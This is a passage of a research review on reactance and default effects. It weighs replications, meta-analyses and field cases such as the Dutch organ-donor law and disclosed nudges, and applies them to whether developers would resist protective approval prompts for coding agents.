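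The finding has held up only in part. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer tried in 2007 to repeat the version of the experiment with a medium-sized minimum, and described the attempt as unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 students. As in the original, some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

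Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students the questionnaire that Falk and Kosfeld had used, which asks how motivated people would be in imaginary workplaces. The students' answers resembled those in the original study, but their behavior in the game did not. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee, so that transfers cost them nothing. This time, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits.

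So people reacted more strongly against control when nothing was at stake. This may be because generosity is free in a hypothetical game, so more people give a lot when nobody controls them. A minimum would then restrain fewer selfish agents and could destroy more goodwill. Whatever the reason, a survey asking developers how they would respond to mandatory prompts could exaggerate the backlash.

The granola experiment and the flat-fee game changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Students in the granola experiment defied the advice only when their choice could affect what they received, and those in the random-bar group had no control over the outcome. Players in the flat-fee game could still choose freely and lost no money by resisting. The results suggest that people resist most when they have a real choice and little to lose. Turning off a prompt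 largely fits that description, although people can lose a lot if the agent then makes a serious mistake.

The agent in this game can't give less than the minimum, however much they resent it, whereas a developer can remove a protective default. The game is therefore better evidence of what people do with the freedom they have left, such as approving commands without reading them, than of how many would opt out.

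### Few direct replications of the classic experiments

The classic reactance studies of the 1960s and 1970s have few direct replications, which repeat an earlier experiment as closely as possible. Most later research has tested the general idea with new messages and measures. The many experiments on commanding language make it unlikely that reactance is a fluke, but they don't show that any particular early result would replicate.

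Sensenig and Brehm found that a curt note moved students away from an opinion they already held. The studies of commanding language can't confirm this, because getting angrier at a message is different from giving up a position one already favors.

Brehm predicted that even welcome instructions can provoke reactance, as when a man who usually plays golf on Sundays loses interest because his wife tells him he has to play. Fitzsimons and Lehmann's data come closer to testing this, because some of their students received a recommendation for the product that most people found attractive. In both experiments that measured trait reactance, highly reactant students chose the recommended product somewhat less often than the others (53% vs. 63% for the granola bar and 47% vs. 53% for the car). These differences could easily be due to chance, and a magazine's recommendation is gentler than a note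 that begins "I've decided", so the prediction remains open.

### From messages to settings

In most of this research, people read something and report how they feel, but a team choosing a default needs to know what people will do with a setting over months. The health topics also make the findings harder to apply, because following advice to drink less means giving up something enjoyable, while answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds of attention. Ma and colleagues excluded studies of behavior that mainly helps others, such as organ donation, so their averages may not apply to a developer whose mistakes would harm an employer or its customers.

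Some evidence comes from other fields. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with about 250 people each, that used appeals to protect the environment. Changing only the images, such as whether a face looked angry or happy, affected how threatened people felt and how far the appeal persuaded them. Political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version. The effect of the images suggests that a prompt could seem pushy because of its design, for instance a red warning icon, even if its words are polite.

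The commanding messages in experiments can also be harsher than anything a real organization would publish. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* makes this criticism of an earlier study of organ donation, whose threatening message opened with "Stop the denial!" and implied that people who declined to donate were unreasonable. Few software companies would write a prompt like that. If their usual choice is between "Approve this command?" and "Review this command before it runs", the difference in anger is probably much smaller than the average in experiments.

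The closest evidence on settings comes from *Don't touch that dial*, which examined how about 500 people responded when a smart thermostat changed its temperature setting. The wording of the notice accounted for about 13% of the variation in perceived threat to freedom and 8% of the variation in anger, after allowing for the other factors the researchers varied. The temperature itself accounted for only 2% of the variation in threat but 5% in anger. So uncomfortable settings annoyed people without making them feel much more controlled, which supports the earlier warning that anger alone can't identify reactance.

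Most experiments also show people a message only once. A developer may see dozens of prompts in a day, and irritation could build up or fade as prompts become familiar. Research on everyday pressure gives some idea of the effects of repetition. *Does preference for self‐reliance moderate associations of health‐related social control* followed patients after cardiac rehabilitation and people who were trying to quit smoking, and recorded how much their partners and others pressured them each day. In both groups, people were more likely to show above-average resistance on days when they felt more pressure. The cardiac patients also exercised less on those days. Among the smokers, pressure made no detectable difference to whether they abstained.

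These studies followed people's daily lives over many days, so they complement laboratory experiments. But they can't show that pressure caused the resistance, because a worried partner may push harder on a day when the patient has already refused to exercise. A partner is also harder to ignore than software. Experiments that change the default and count how many people keep it give more direct evidence about protective defaults.

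## How often defaults backfire, and in which cases

Researchers who change a default and count what people choose rarely find that fewer people choose an option when it is the default. The main meta-analysis contains two clear reversals, both from small medical studies that did not measure reactance. In the best-known case outside the laboratory, many Dutch people opted out of organ donation, but the number of donors probably did not fall.

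### The base rate

Jachimowicz and colleagues collected 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out with opt-in. Significantly more people chose an option when it was the default in 46 datasets, significantly fewer did in two, and the other ten showed no significant difference. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

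Two clear reversals in 58 datasets is about 3%, but some of the ten unclear results could also be reversals that were too small to detect. The spread of the results allows a rough estimate of how often defaults backfire. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for about 98% of the variation, and the width of the confidence interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.57. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 12% of them are below zero, because zero is 0.68 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations below the average effect of 0.68. That is about seven of the 58 datasets, which is consistent with two clear reversals and a few more among the unclear results. The estimate is too high if the true distribution has a long tail of very effective defaults and few harmful ones.

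The meta-analysis leaves out active choice, so a default that beat opt-in but did worse than asking people to choose would count among the 46 successes.

### What publication bias could hide

Publication bias could inflate this average too, if null results went unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked by plotting each result against its precision. Without bias, the results should scatter evenly around the average. The plot was somewhat uneven, but the eight results that seemed to be missing were large positive ones, and filling them in raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. A second test found no significant unevenness. Such tests are unreliable when results vary this much, and the researchers advise caution.

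In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data with models that allow for significant results being easier to publish. The average fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

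The 0.04 averages defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, so it is not an estimate for defaults alone. Maier and colleagues also found that the effects varied, so some nudges could work well even if the average is close to zero. The evidence for defaults includes very large trials, such as one that tested automatic enrollment in green electricity with 41,952 German households. A trial that large can reach significance without a lucky result. I think defaults usually work, but the average of 0.68 may be too high.

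The effect of publication bias on the count of backfires is harder to determine. Researchers may not publish studies in which a default failed, which would make backfire look rarer than it is. But a reversal is surprising, and journals may accept a small study with a surprising result that they would have rejected with an expected one, which would make backfire look more common.

### Two medical defaults that lost to opting in

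*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) identifies the two negative results. One concerns colonoscopies and the other a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection that can cause cancer.

Narula, Ramprasad and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing Colonoscopies*, followed 81 patients aged 60 to 70 who were due for a repeat colonoscopy at two clinics in the American Midwest. Some got a letter asking them to call and book an appointment. The others got a letter with an appointment already booked, which they could change or cancel. Of the 41 patients asked to call, 35 (85%) attended, compared with 25 of the 40 (63%) whose appointment was already booked.

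The researchers had predicted this because they expected a ready-made appointment to feel controlling and people already anxious about the procedure to push back. But they did not ask patients whether they felt controlled. A patient who calls to book also picks a convenient time and makes a small commitment to turn up, and either could explain the difference without reactance.

The study has other weaknesses. The article does not describe random assignment. The clinics sent the consent form only after a patient had an appointment, so the count may be missing some people who ignored the letter asking them to call. In the group asked to call, 35 patients attended even though only 33 called the appointment desk, which was supposed to be the only way to get an appointment.

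For the same disease, however, an opt-out default raised screening when the test was a kit that people complete at home. In one of the experiments described in University of Pennsylvania's *Default Options to Optimize Colorectal Cancer Screening Outreach*, 29% took part in screening under an opt-out approach and 10% under an opt-in approach, according to Mehta (2024), in *Applying Principles of Behavioral Economics to Colorectal Cancer Screening*. A home kit spares people the bowel preparation and the procedure, so accepting the default is much less of a burden. The flu clinic's pre-booked appointments, which also raised uptake, were for a shot that takes a few minutes.

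The HPV study has a better design, but nobody in it made a real decision. In *Default Policies and Parents’ Consent for School-Located HPV Vaccination*, Reiter, McRee and colleagues asked 404 American parents in 2010 to imagine that their son's new school offered the vaccine. They randomly assigned each parent to one of three versions. In the opt-in version, the school would vaccinate the boy only if the parents returned a form requesting it. In the opt-out version, it would vaccinate him unless they returned a form refusing. In the neutral version, the form asked them to say yes or no.

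| Parents | Opt-in | Neutral | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the vaccine within a year (121) | 75% consented | 62% | 52% |
| Undecided (283) | 41% consented | 34% | 34% |

Only the difference between opt-in (75% consented) and opt-out (52%) was statistically significant. The odds of consenting were 2.72 times as high under opt-in, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 7.00, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a very large one. Consent was not detectably lower under opt-out than with the neutral form, the closest thing here to active choice.

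The result is still worrying, because these parents had said they wanted the vaccine. Brehm's theory predicts that some people will turn down an option they like when they feel pushed toward it. Reiter and colleagues, who had expected the opposite result, speculate that parents may have seen the opt-out form as a threat to their authority. They also suggest that parents may have mistaken it for a compulsory program, a controversial idea at the time. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* lists the study as an example of reactance, although the study did not measure reactance.

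The experiment also removed the main advantage of an opt-out arrangement. Every parent had to pick an answer, whereas at a real school some would forget the form. Under opt-out their sons would get the vaccine, and under opt-in they would not. If a share *f* of the parents who wanted the vaccine never returned the form, and the rest chose as they did in the experiment, the two arrangements would tie when

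*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.52 = (1 − *f*) × 0.75

which gives *f* ≈ 0.19. So if more than about a fifth of these parents forgot, the opt-out program would vaccinate more of their sons despite the irritation.

The colonoscopy and HPV studies each compared groups of about 40 people. With groups that small, a difference must be about 21 percentage points to reach significance, and both studies found 23. Small studies whose results barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects, so even if both reversals are real, the true differences are probably smaller.

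### Defaults that ask people to pay

Green electricity is the best-known example of a default producing lower uptake than active choice. Hedlin and Sunstein (2016), in *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use*, asked 1,245 people online about hypothetical energy programs. Some had green energy as the default, some had standard energy, and others had to choose between the two. More people ended up with green energy when they had to choose than under either default, mainly because many opted out of the green default when green energy cost more. Under active choice, green energy stayed fairly popular even at a higher price.

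This result meets the definition of backfire used here, but enrollment can be lower under a default than under active choice either because the default puts people off or because active choice encourages them to enroll. Hedlin and Sunstein found evidence for both. People who had to choose felt guiltier about turning green energy down, and those who felt guiltier were more likely to enroll. People also approved less of the green default than of the standard one, which the researchers take as a sign of reactance. But this difference appeared only when green energy cost extra, so it could equally be an objection to paying more.

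In a 2014 experiment by Katharina Momsen and Thomas Stoerk, 69.7% of participants chose green energy when it was the default, compared with 48.2% when they had to make an active choice. So a team can't assume that active choice will beat a default, even for something that costs money.

Defaults generally seem to be weaker for environmental choices. In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, their effect was about half a standard deviation smaller for these choices than for others, although the difference was only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases. The researchers speculate that people hold firmer views about the environment than about most things they buy, which would make them harder to influence in either direction.

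A suggested tip, like the protective default in the hypothetical trial, can succeed on average and still put some people off. *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour* (2015) cites the tips suggested on New York taxi touchscreens as an example of a policy that can provoke reactance. Kareem Haggag and Giovanni Paci studied millions of these rides and found that higher suggestions raised the average tip but also led more passengers to leave no tip by card.

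### The Dutch organ-donor vote

On September 13, 2016, the Dutch lower house passed a bill to make adults potential organ donors unless they registered an objection. The vote was 75 to 74, according to the notice sent to the Eerste Kamer (2016), the Dutch senate. Krijnen and colleagues report that in the following month, the number of people registering a refusal rose to about 40 times its earlier level.

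The absolute numbers are less dramatic. NL Times' *Thousands de-register as organ donor after new law* (2016) reported that on the day of the vote and the day after, the register received 23,000 new entries, 19,000 of them refusals, and 4,495 existing donors withdrew their consent. In October a donor drive brought in a record 50,000 registrations, about 38,000 of them refusals, based on the 76% share in DutchNews.nl's *New Dutch organ donation drive results massive ‘no’ vote* (2016). NL Times' *More Dutch say 'no' to donating organs* reported that by the following summer, total refusals had grown by 152,000 since early 2016, to 1.71 million, while consents had grown by 36,000, to 3.6 million. The 152,000 extra refusals amounted to about 1% of the population aged 12 and over.

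The fortyfold rise was so large partly because refusals had been rare. The number of registered refusals had barely changed between 2014 and 2016. Krijnen and colleagues note that refusals slowly returned to their earlier rate after the spike. Refusals spiked again when the senate approved the bill in February 2018. Almost 29,500 people then joined the register, 24,500 of them to refuse, and more than 6,000 already on it switched to no, according to DutchNews.nl's *New organ donor law prompts flurry of ‘no donation’ registrations* (2018).

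Preference alone can explain most of these refusals. People who did not want to donate could stay off the register under the old law, but the new law would make them potential donors unless they recorded a refusal. They could have waited until the law was about to take effect, years later, but the news had reminded them.

The 4,495 people who withdrew their consent are harder to explain this way, because the bill changed nothing for people who had already said yes. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that many saw the bill as an attempt to manipulate them, particularly if they distrusted politicians, and refused in protest. Many announced their refusals on social media, which fits that account. The researchers call their analysis speculative, and it offers no way to separate reactance, distrust and signaling. Only about one registered donor in 800 withdrew in those two days.

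The law took effect on July 1, 2020. The table combines figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Nearly half of Dutch population included in Donor Register* (2020) and *10.7 million adults have registered their organ donation choice*.

| Share of Dutch adults | January 2020 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 27% | 35% |
| Refuse | 16% | 31% |
| Let someone else decide | 6% | 11% |
| No choice recorded | 51% | 24%, now listed as "no objection" |

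The share of adults counted as potential donors in the Dutch register rose from 27% to 59%, because the law added everyone who recorded no choice. Refusals also almost doubled, and they grew by about twice as much as consents, which a critic could call a backlash. The numbers have hardly changed since. In 2025 the register held 4.78 million consents, 3.33 million people with no objection and 4.33 million refusals, according to Statistics Netherlands' *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*.

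Registration does not always lead to donation, because doctors still talk to the family, who can prevent it if they convincingly show that the person did not want to donate. A family may also find silence less persuasive than an explicit yes. NTS, the Dutch transplant foundation, reports a slight increase in donors and transplants in recent years, which may have other causes. So the default probably did not reduce the number of actual donors, but it added far fewer of them than it added registrations.

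Requiring people to choose can provoke refusals too. In the early 1990s, Virginia and Texas began asking people to say yes or no to organ donation when they got or renewed a driver's license. Krijnen and colleagues report that refusals rose markedly in both states. Part of such a rise is automatic, because people who were already reluctant but had never said so are now recorded as refusing.

### Defaults that lose through experience

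Roth and colleagues reversed the usual default effect without a pushy message or a default-setter whose motives seemed suspect. Their participants played 100 rounds of an online game, choosing between two options, one of them marked as the recommended default. After each round they saw what both options had paid.

In the "protective" version of the game, the other option paid 1 point more than the default in 90% of rounds and 10 points less in the remaining 10%. Rejecting the default therefore changed the average payoff per round by

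0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points

In one version, the default was slightly better overall, but in nine rounds out of ten the player could see that it had been the worse choice. In the "dominant" version, the default always gave 0.1 points more. The average advantage was the same in both versions, so only the pattern of wins and losses differed.

In the first experiment, with 180 people, players took the default 88% of the time in the dominant version and 36% in the protective one. In the second, with 165 people, the game selected the default in advance, as most software does, and players kept it 89% and 33% of the time. In the first round, 90% kept the preselected option, so players did not start out hostile to it. By the third round of the protective version, only 38% kept it.

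The researchers explain this with the small-sample idea described earlier, that people judge a default by a handful of past cases. A player who recalls five random rounds has a 59% chance of recalling no large loss, and rejecting the default then looks better. If the five include one large loss, rejecting looks worse by an average of 1.2 points a round. The model therefore predicts that experienced players will take the default about 41% of the time, which is close to what they did.

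This is good evidence that people can abandon a protective default without feeling that it threatens their freedom, but weaker evidence of backfire. The two options swapped places at random, so without the label players could not have told them apart and would have picked the safe one half the time by chance. The label let them avoid the safe option as well as find it. Roth and colleagues expect a default to help a little when people can already tell the options apart. Their model predicts that experienced players would choose the safe option 46% of the time with a default and 40% without one, though they did not run that experiment.

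Roth and colleagues think the same process could explain the colonoscopy and HPV results. Both defaults guard against an unlikely harm, require people to do something, and may remind them of earlier unpleasant appointments that turned out to be unnecessary. All the colonoscopy patients had had the procedure before. This explanation fits the results about as well as reactance does, and neither study can distinguish the two.

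### Protective defaults that people keep

Many protective defaults provoke no visible resistance. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. So a default can succeed even when it reduces people's take-home pay, at least if the money still belongs to them.

Privacy settings are closer to a coding agent's approval setting, because both are software defaults that most people never asked for. In a field experiment published in 2025, Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin changed the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. Many people dismissed the banner without choosing, which left the default in place. When the banner presented the options plainly, people accepted all cookies more than half the time.

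These results suggest that a privacy-protecting default would cover many people who would have agreed to tracking if asked. They would stay protected because they don't care enough to change the setting, and perhaps because they don't know what it is. This weak acceptance lasts as long as the default doesn't interrupt them the way an approval prompt does. A cookie setting that blocks trackers meets this condition.

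### Who benefits and who pays

The cases can be sorted by whom the default serves and what it asks of the person choosing.

| Default | Who mainly benefits | What it costs the chooser | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green electricity | Everyone | A higher bill | Fewer enrolled than under active choice in one experiment, more in another |
| Suggested taxi tips | The driver | Money | Higher average tips, but more passengers left none |
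| Organ donation | Transplant patients | Nothing while alive | More refusals, and more potential donors |
| HPV vaccine at school | The chooser's son | Three injections for the son | Fewer consented than under opt-in, among parents who wanted it |
| Ready-made colonoscopy appointment | The chooser | An unpleasant procedure | Fewer attended than under opt-in |
| Safe option in a repeated game | The chooser | A small loss in most rounds | Most players learned to reject it |

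Most of the well-known examples of backlash involve defaults that serve other people or cost the chooser money. The expensive computer monitor that Brown and Krishna's suspicious shoppers might reject is this kind of default, since it benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. People who opt out of such defaults may just be protecting their own interests, so these cases are poor evidence of how people respond to a default meant to keep them safe.

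However, defaults meant to help people can still backfire. The two significant reversals in the meta-analysis both come from defaults that protect the chooser or the chooser's child. Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested whether defaults work better when the choice mainly benefits the chooser, or worse when it has real financial consequences, and found no significant difference for either. With 58 very different datasets, these tests could easily have missed a moderate difference.

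Whether a default backfires may depend more on the burden it places on people than on whom it serves. In all three protective cases, accepting the default meant putting up with something unpleasant or losing a little most of the time, in return for protection that people would rarely notice. None of the cases involves a protective setting that works unnoticed and burdens no one. Approval prompts resemble the three cases because every prompt interrupts the developer, who benefits only on the rare occasion when the agent is about to do harm.

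## Whether people resist once they know a default is steering them

People who are told that a default may influence them usually keep it about as often as people who aren't told, and in some experiments they keep it more often. But in most of these experiments, people made one quick decision with little at stake, so the results are weaker evidence about a default that interrupts someone's work every day.

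### Why disclosure is a test

People are unlikely to rebel against steering they haven't noticed. Researchers can therefore test for reactance by telling some randomly chosen participants that a default may influence them. If people dislike being steered, those who were told should opt out more often than those who weren't.

The philosopher Luc Bovens made a similar prediction in 2009, writing that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". He thought, for example, that rearranging a school cafeteria to promote healthy food might work less well if the school told students why. A 2011 House of Lords report likewise warned that full disclosure might make such measures less effective.

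If disclosure weakens a default, Bovens is right, but reactance may not be the reason. People who learn about the influence may ignore it and choose what they would have chosen anyway, which reduces the default's effect toward zero. Strong reactance would lead fewer people to choose the option than if it had never been the default. Disclosure can also make whoever set the default seem honest or self-serving.

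### Medical forms, hot chocolate and apartments

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, such as a ventilator or a feeding tube, with an answer already ticked for each. The ticked answers favored prolonging life for some people and comfort for others. The article gives the sample as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.

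Before starting, some participants read a notice that defined defaults, said the two groups had opposite answers ticked, and explained how to change them. Without this notice, 47% chose comfort when it was the default and 30% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. With the notice, the figures were 51% and 41%, a gap of about 10 points.

The notice seems to have weakened the default, but the pattern doesn't look like reactance. People who knew they had the comfort default kept it slightly more often than those who didn't know. The gap between the two default groups narrowed mainly because people with the life-prolonging default moved toward comfort, which more than three-quarters of participants named as their overall goal. Participants also learned from the notice that others had the opposite default, so they had little reason to take their own as a recommendation.

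The remaining participants learned about the default only after they had finished. They then filled in a second form with nothing ticked, which gave them an easy chance to undo the default's influence. Most didn't, and those who had started with the comfort default still chose comfort 11 points more often than the others.

Steffel and colleagues told people what the default was meant to make them do. In one experiment, 429 online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed 9.6 surveys on average when all ten were preselected and 7.0 when only one was, and disclosure made no detectable difference. In another, the researchers offered free hot chocolate to 209 people at a university. With a sign disclosing the default's purpose, 90% took whipped cream when it was included and 2% when they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%.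 Across the experiments the researchers could combine, the default effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without.

Disclosure did change some choices when Steffel and colleagues asked 779 people to imagine renting an apartment with optional upgrades. People who learned which upgrades the landlord wanted them to choose picked fewer luxury ones (4.9 on average, compared with 6.1), whether or not the upgrades were the default. But disclosure did not change how many environmentally friendly upgrades they picked. If the landlord's wishes alone had provoked reactance, people should have picked fewer of both kinds. Distrust explains the difference better, because people saw the luxury upgrades as benefiting the landlord and not society.

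### Climate donations

Few of these experiments measured reactance directly, but Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues did in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* In June 2016 they gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a fund that buys carbon emission permits and takes them out of use. Most students saw one button for donating the default of €8 and another for entering a different amount. Some also read that the default "might have an influence on your decision", that it "is meant to encourage higher contributions", or both.

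| What students saw | Average donation | Share who gave the default €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default without a notice | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default and its possible influence | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default and its purpose | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, influence and purpose | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly. After donating, the students rated how much the default threatened their freedom and how angry it made them, and completed the Hong scale of trait reactance. The notices did not detectably increase perceived threat or anger. Students high in trait reactance responded to the notices much as the others did.

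These null results are weak evidence, because each group had only about 43 students. With groups that small, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a notice's effect only if it cut the average donation by about €1.80. The default itself had raised donations by only €1.57, so they could easily have missed a notice that cancelled its whole effect. Nine of 46 students gave the default €8 without a notice, and three of 43, the lowest share in the table, did so after reading only about the default's influence. This difference could be chance or the start of a real backlash. Detecting a difference between more and less reactant students would take an even larger sample.

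Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, ran a similar experiment online with 623 people. Participants divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and the researchers paid out one decision in ten. When the default was to donate everything, 19% kept it. Among people who also read that the amount was "pre-selected so as to achieve maximal donations", 28% kept it, or 26% if the sentence was in bold. These differences could be due to chance.

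The notices seemed to affect mainly the people who took longer to decide. Among the slower half of participants, they raised the share who kept the default from 13% to about 30%, while the faster half hardly changed. People higher in trait reactance were less likely to keep the default the longer they took to decide, with or without a notice. This is some of the only evidence that links trait reactance to leaving a default.

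The link still needs replication, because it appeared only when the researchers took decision time into account, and people set their own pace. Someone who reads a notice carefully will take longer than someone who skips it, so the slower people in different groups may not be comparable. The default in this experiment also had almost no effect for a notice to weaken, since 17% of people donated everything even without it.

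### Disclosures that the law requires

Companies often disclose things because they have to. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in two experiments with about 365 people. Participants chose how long a study to take part in, with the same pay for any length, and the researchers had preselected 11 to 13 minutes. Some participants also read an explanation of the preselection, which said that the researchers were giving it either voluntarily or because the law required them to.

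| Share who kept the default | No explanation | Legally required explanation | Voluntary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 61% | 57% | 94% |
| Second experiment | 44% | 53% | 71% |

In the first experiment, the voluntary explanation was in larger print with a colored frame, which probably exaggerated its advantage. In the second, both explanations were equally prominent, and the voluntary one still did better. The legally required explanation made little difference in either experiment, so it did not appear to drive people away.

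Participants had little reason to object to the researchers' goal, and many people trust academics more than companies. Paunov and colleagues expect more skepticism toward commercial disclosures, such as cookie notices that begin "We care about your privacy". Coding-agent vendors are companies too, so users may be more skeptical when these vendors explain their defaults.

### How far to trust the null results

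Reviews of these experiments generally find that disclosure does no harm. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies and concluded that disclosed defaults work about as well as undisclosed ones. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults. On average, disclosure made people more likely to do what the nudge encouraged and had no detectable effect on how they felt about it. In 2023, Patrik Michaelsen and Cass Sunstein wrote that Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified".

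That conclusion is too strong, because the benefit of disclosure in the meta-analysis disappeared when the researchers included only studies that also had a group with no nudge, although this left them with far fewer results. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of a nudge's effect survives disclosure. Michaelsen himself was more cautious a year later, writing in *Transparency and nudging* (2024) that a verdict may be premature and describing several problems with the experiments.

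Disclosure often fails to inform people. In several studies, only about half the participants could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice they had just seen. Many people also notice a default without being told, as 71% of students did in one study. If most people in both the group that was told and the group that wasn't know about the default, or most in both don't, comparing the groups reveals little about the effect of knowing. But Paunov and colleagues found that more than 80% of their participants had noticed the preselected option, and most kept it anyway.

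The notice itself can also persuade people. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which a disclosure message influenced people more than the default did. A friendly explanation could therefore irritate some people and win over others, with no change overall.

The low stakes are also a concern, since many of the choices were hypothetical and others involved a few cents. Only one default study with real stakes in Michaelsen's review found disclosure to be harmful. In that study, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed. One result among many could be chance, but it suggests that disclosure isn't always harmless.

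Most experiments also promoted goals that participants could easily support, such as charity or protecting the climate. A developer may agree that agents shouldn't delete files by mistake and still care more about finishing a task quickly.

As with the experiments on messages, the biggest gap in the evidence is that participants typically encountered a default only once, while approval prompts recur. Only two of the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The experiments still suggest that learning about a default rarely makes people reject it, so explaining why the prompts are there probably carries little risk for a vendor.

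### Feeling pressured without opting out

Opt-out rates can miss people who keep a default but dislike it. To find them, researchers have to ask people how the choice felt.

In 2020, Arvanitis and colleagues asked 139 people to choose a hypothetical health insurance plan. When there were three plans, preselecting one lowered people's ratings on one of three measures of autonomy (the sense of being in control of a decision). It did not affect the other two measures, or any of the three when there were nine plans. Each group had about 35 people, so the single negative result could easily be due to chance.

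A larger series of three experiments, with 2,083 online workers, found little loss in people's sense of autonomy. In the first two, people chose appliances for an imaginary apartment and could pay slightly more rent for greener ones. In the third, they could keep a real 20-cent bonus or donate it to hurricane relief. When donating was the default, 44% donated, compared with 36% under active choice and 26% when keeping the money was the default. Average autonomy ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 on a nine-point scale under every arrangement.

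The researchers also used Dillard and Shen's four items to measure perceived threat to freedom. In the donation experiment, people rated the threat at 2.95 out of 9 when donating was the default and 2.55 under active choice. Disclosing how the choice format might influence people raised the average rating from 2.51 to 2.85 but did not significantly change how many donated. People objected to the default about as little as to the other formats. So they seem to have noticed the pressure but mostly not minded it, and the spread of answers gave no sign that the average hid a resentful minority.

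Only about half the people who saw the disclosure in the donation experiment understood it. Among those who did, 43% donated under the default and 42% under active choice, so the default had almost no advantage. They donated about as often as everyone else under the default, so they hadn't rebelled against it. The advantage disappeared because they donated more often than everyone else under active choice. But people who understand a notice may differ from those who don't, for example in how carefully they read, so the disclosure may not be the cause.

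People can keep a default and resent it later. In another of Steffel and colleagues' apartment experiments, the landlord told 817 people, either before or after they chose, how the choice format was likely to influence them. Both groups picked about the same number of upgrades, but those who found out afterward judged the landlord less ethical and were less willing to deal with him again (4.0 compared with 4.7 on a seven-point scale). A vendor that hides its reasons could likewise lose goodwill without seeing more opt-outs.

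It is harder to say how often people feel pressured by a default at the time and keep it anyway. In the donation experiment, donors felt less threatened than people who kept the money. But this was equally true under active choice, where there was no default, so donors may have felt less threatened simply because they liked the cause.

### Thinking about a default

Asking people to think about a default might bring out resentment that a short notice doesn't. Banerjee, John and colleagues tested this in early 2022 with 24,303 people in the G7 countries (*Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support*, 2024). Participants imagined that COVID-19 cases were rising and the government was offering a free booster. In one version, they had to call a clinic to book it. In the other, the government enrolled them automatically and the clinic would call to arrange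 a time, but they could opt out. Some people in each version also wrote a sentence or two about whether the policy was appropriate and would work for them.

The table compares each group with people who had to book for themselves and did not write anything.

| Policy and task | Change in intention to get the booster (scale of 1 to 6) | Change in approval of the government's action (scale of 0 to 10) |
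|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrollment | −0.065 | −0.037 (not significant) |
| Booking for oneself, with reflection | −0.058 | +0.035 (not significant) |
| Automatic enrollment, with reflection | −0.125 | −0.150 |

Automatic enrollment slightly lowered people's intentions, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Reflection lowered intentions by about 0.06 points whether people were enrolled automatically or booked for themselves. It lowered approval only under automatic enrollment, by about 0.11 points, so thinking about the default seems to have made people like it slightly less.

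These effects are tiny, and the study did not measure whether people felt their freedom was threatened. Depending on the group, 31% to 55% of participants could not identify the policy they had just read about. As in the HPV study, everyone had to give an answer, which removed a default's main advantage. Asking whether a policy is "appropriate" may also prompt criticism people would not otherwise have thought of.

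### Whether reactance to nudges is rare

Sunstein (2017), in *Nudges that fail*, lists reactance among the reasons a nudge may not work, "though this appears to be rare". He puts more emphasis on people's existing strong preferences and on others who persuade them to resist the nudge.

A defender of reactance theory could reply that people only have to feel pressured to resist, even if every option remains open. Paunov and colleagues note that the theory links resistance to the mere presence of an attempt to influence people. Bruns and colleagues, in their paper on climate donations, cite research suggesting that people react even to subtle or subliminal threats. They also cite Arad and Rubinstein, who found that some people chose the opposite of what a government was encouraging, apparently in protest. But Arad and Rubinstein inferred this motive from people's choices and did not measure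 reactance.

The reply explains how a default could provoke reactance, while Sunstein's claim is about how often it does. The disclosure experiments mostly support him, since people rarely felt much threat and seldom abandoned a default because they knew about it. But his claim is about nudges that fail, so it leaves out people who resent a default but keep it.

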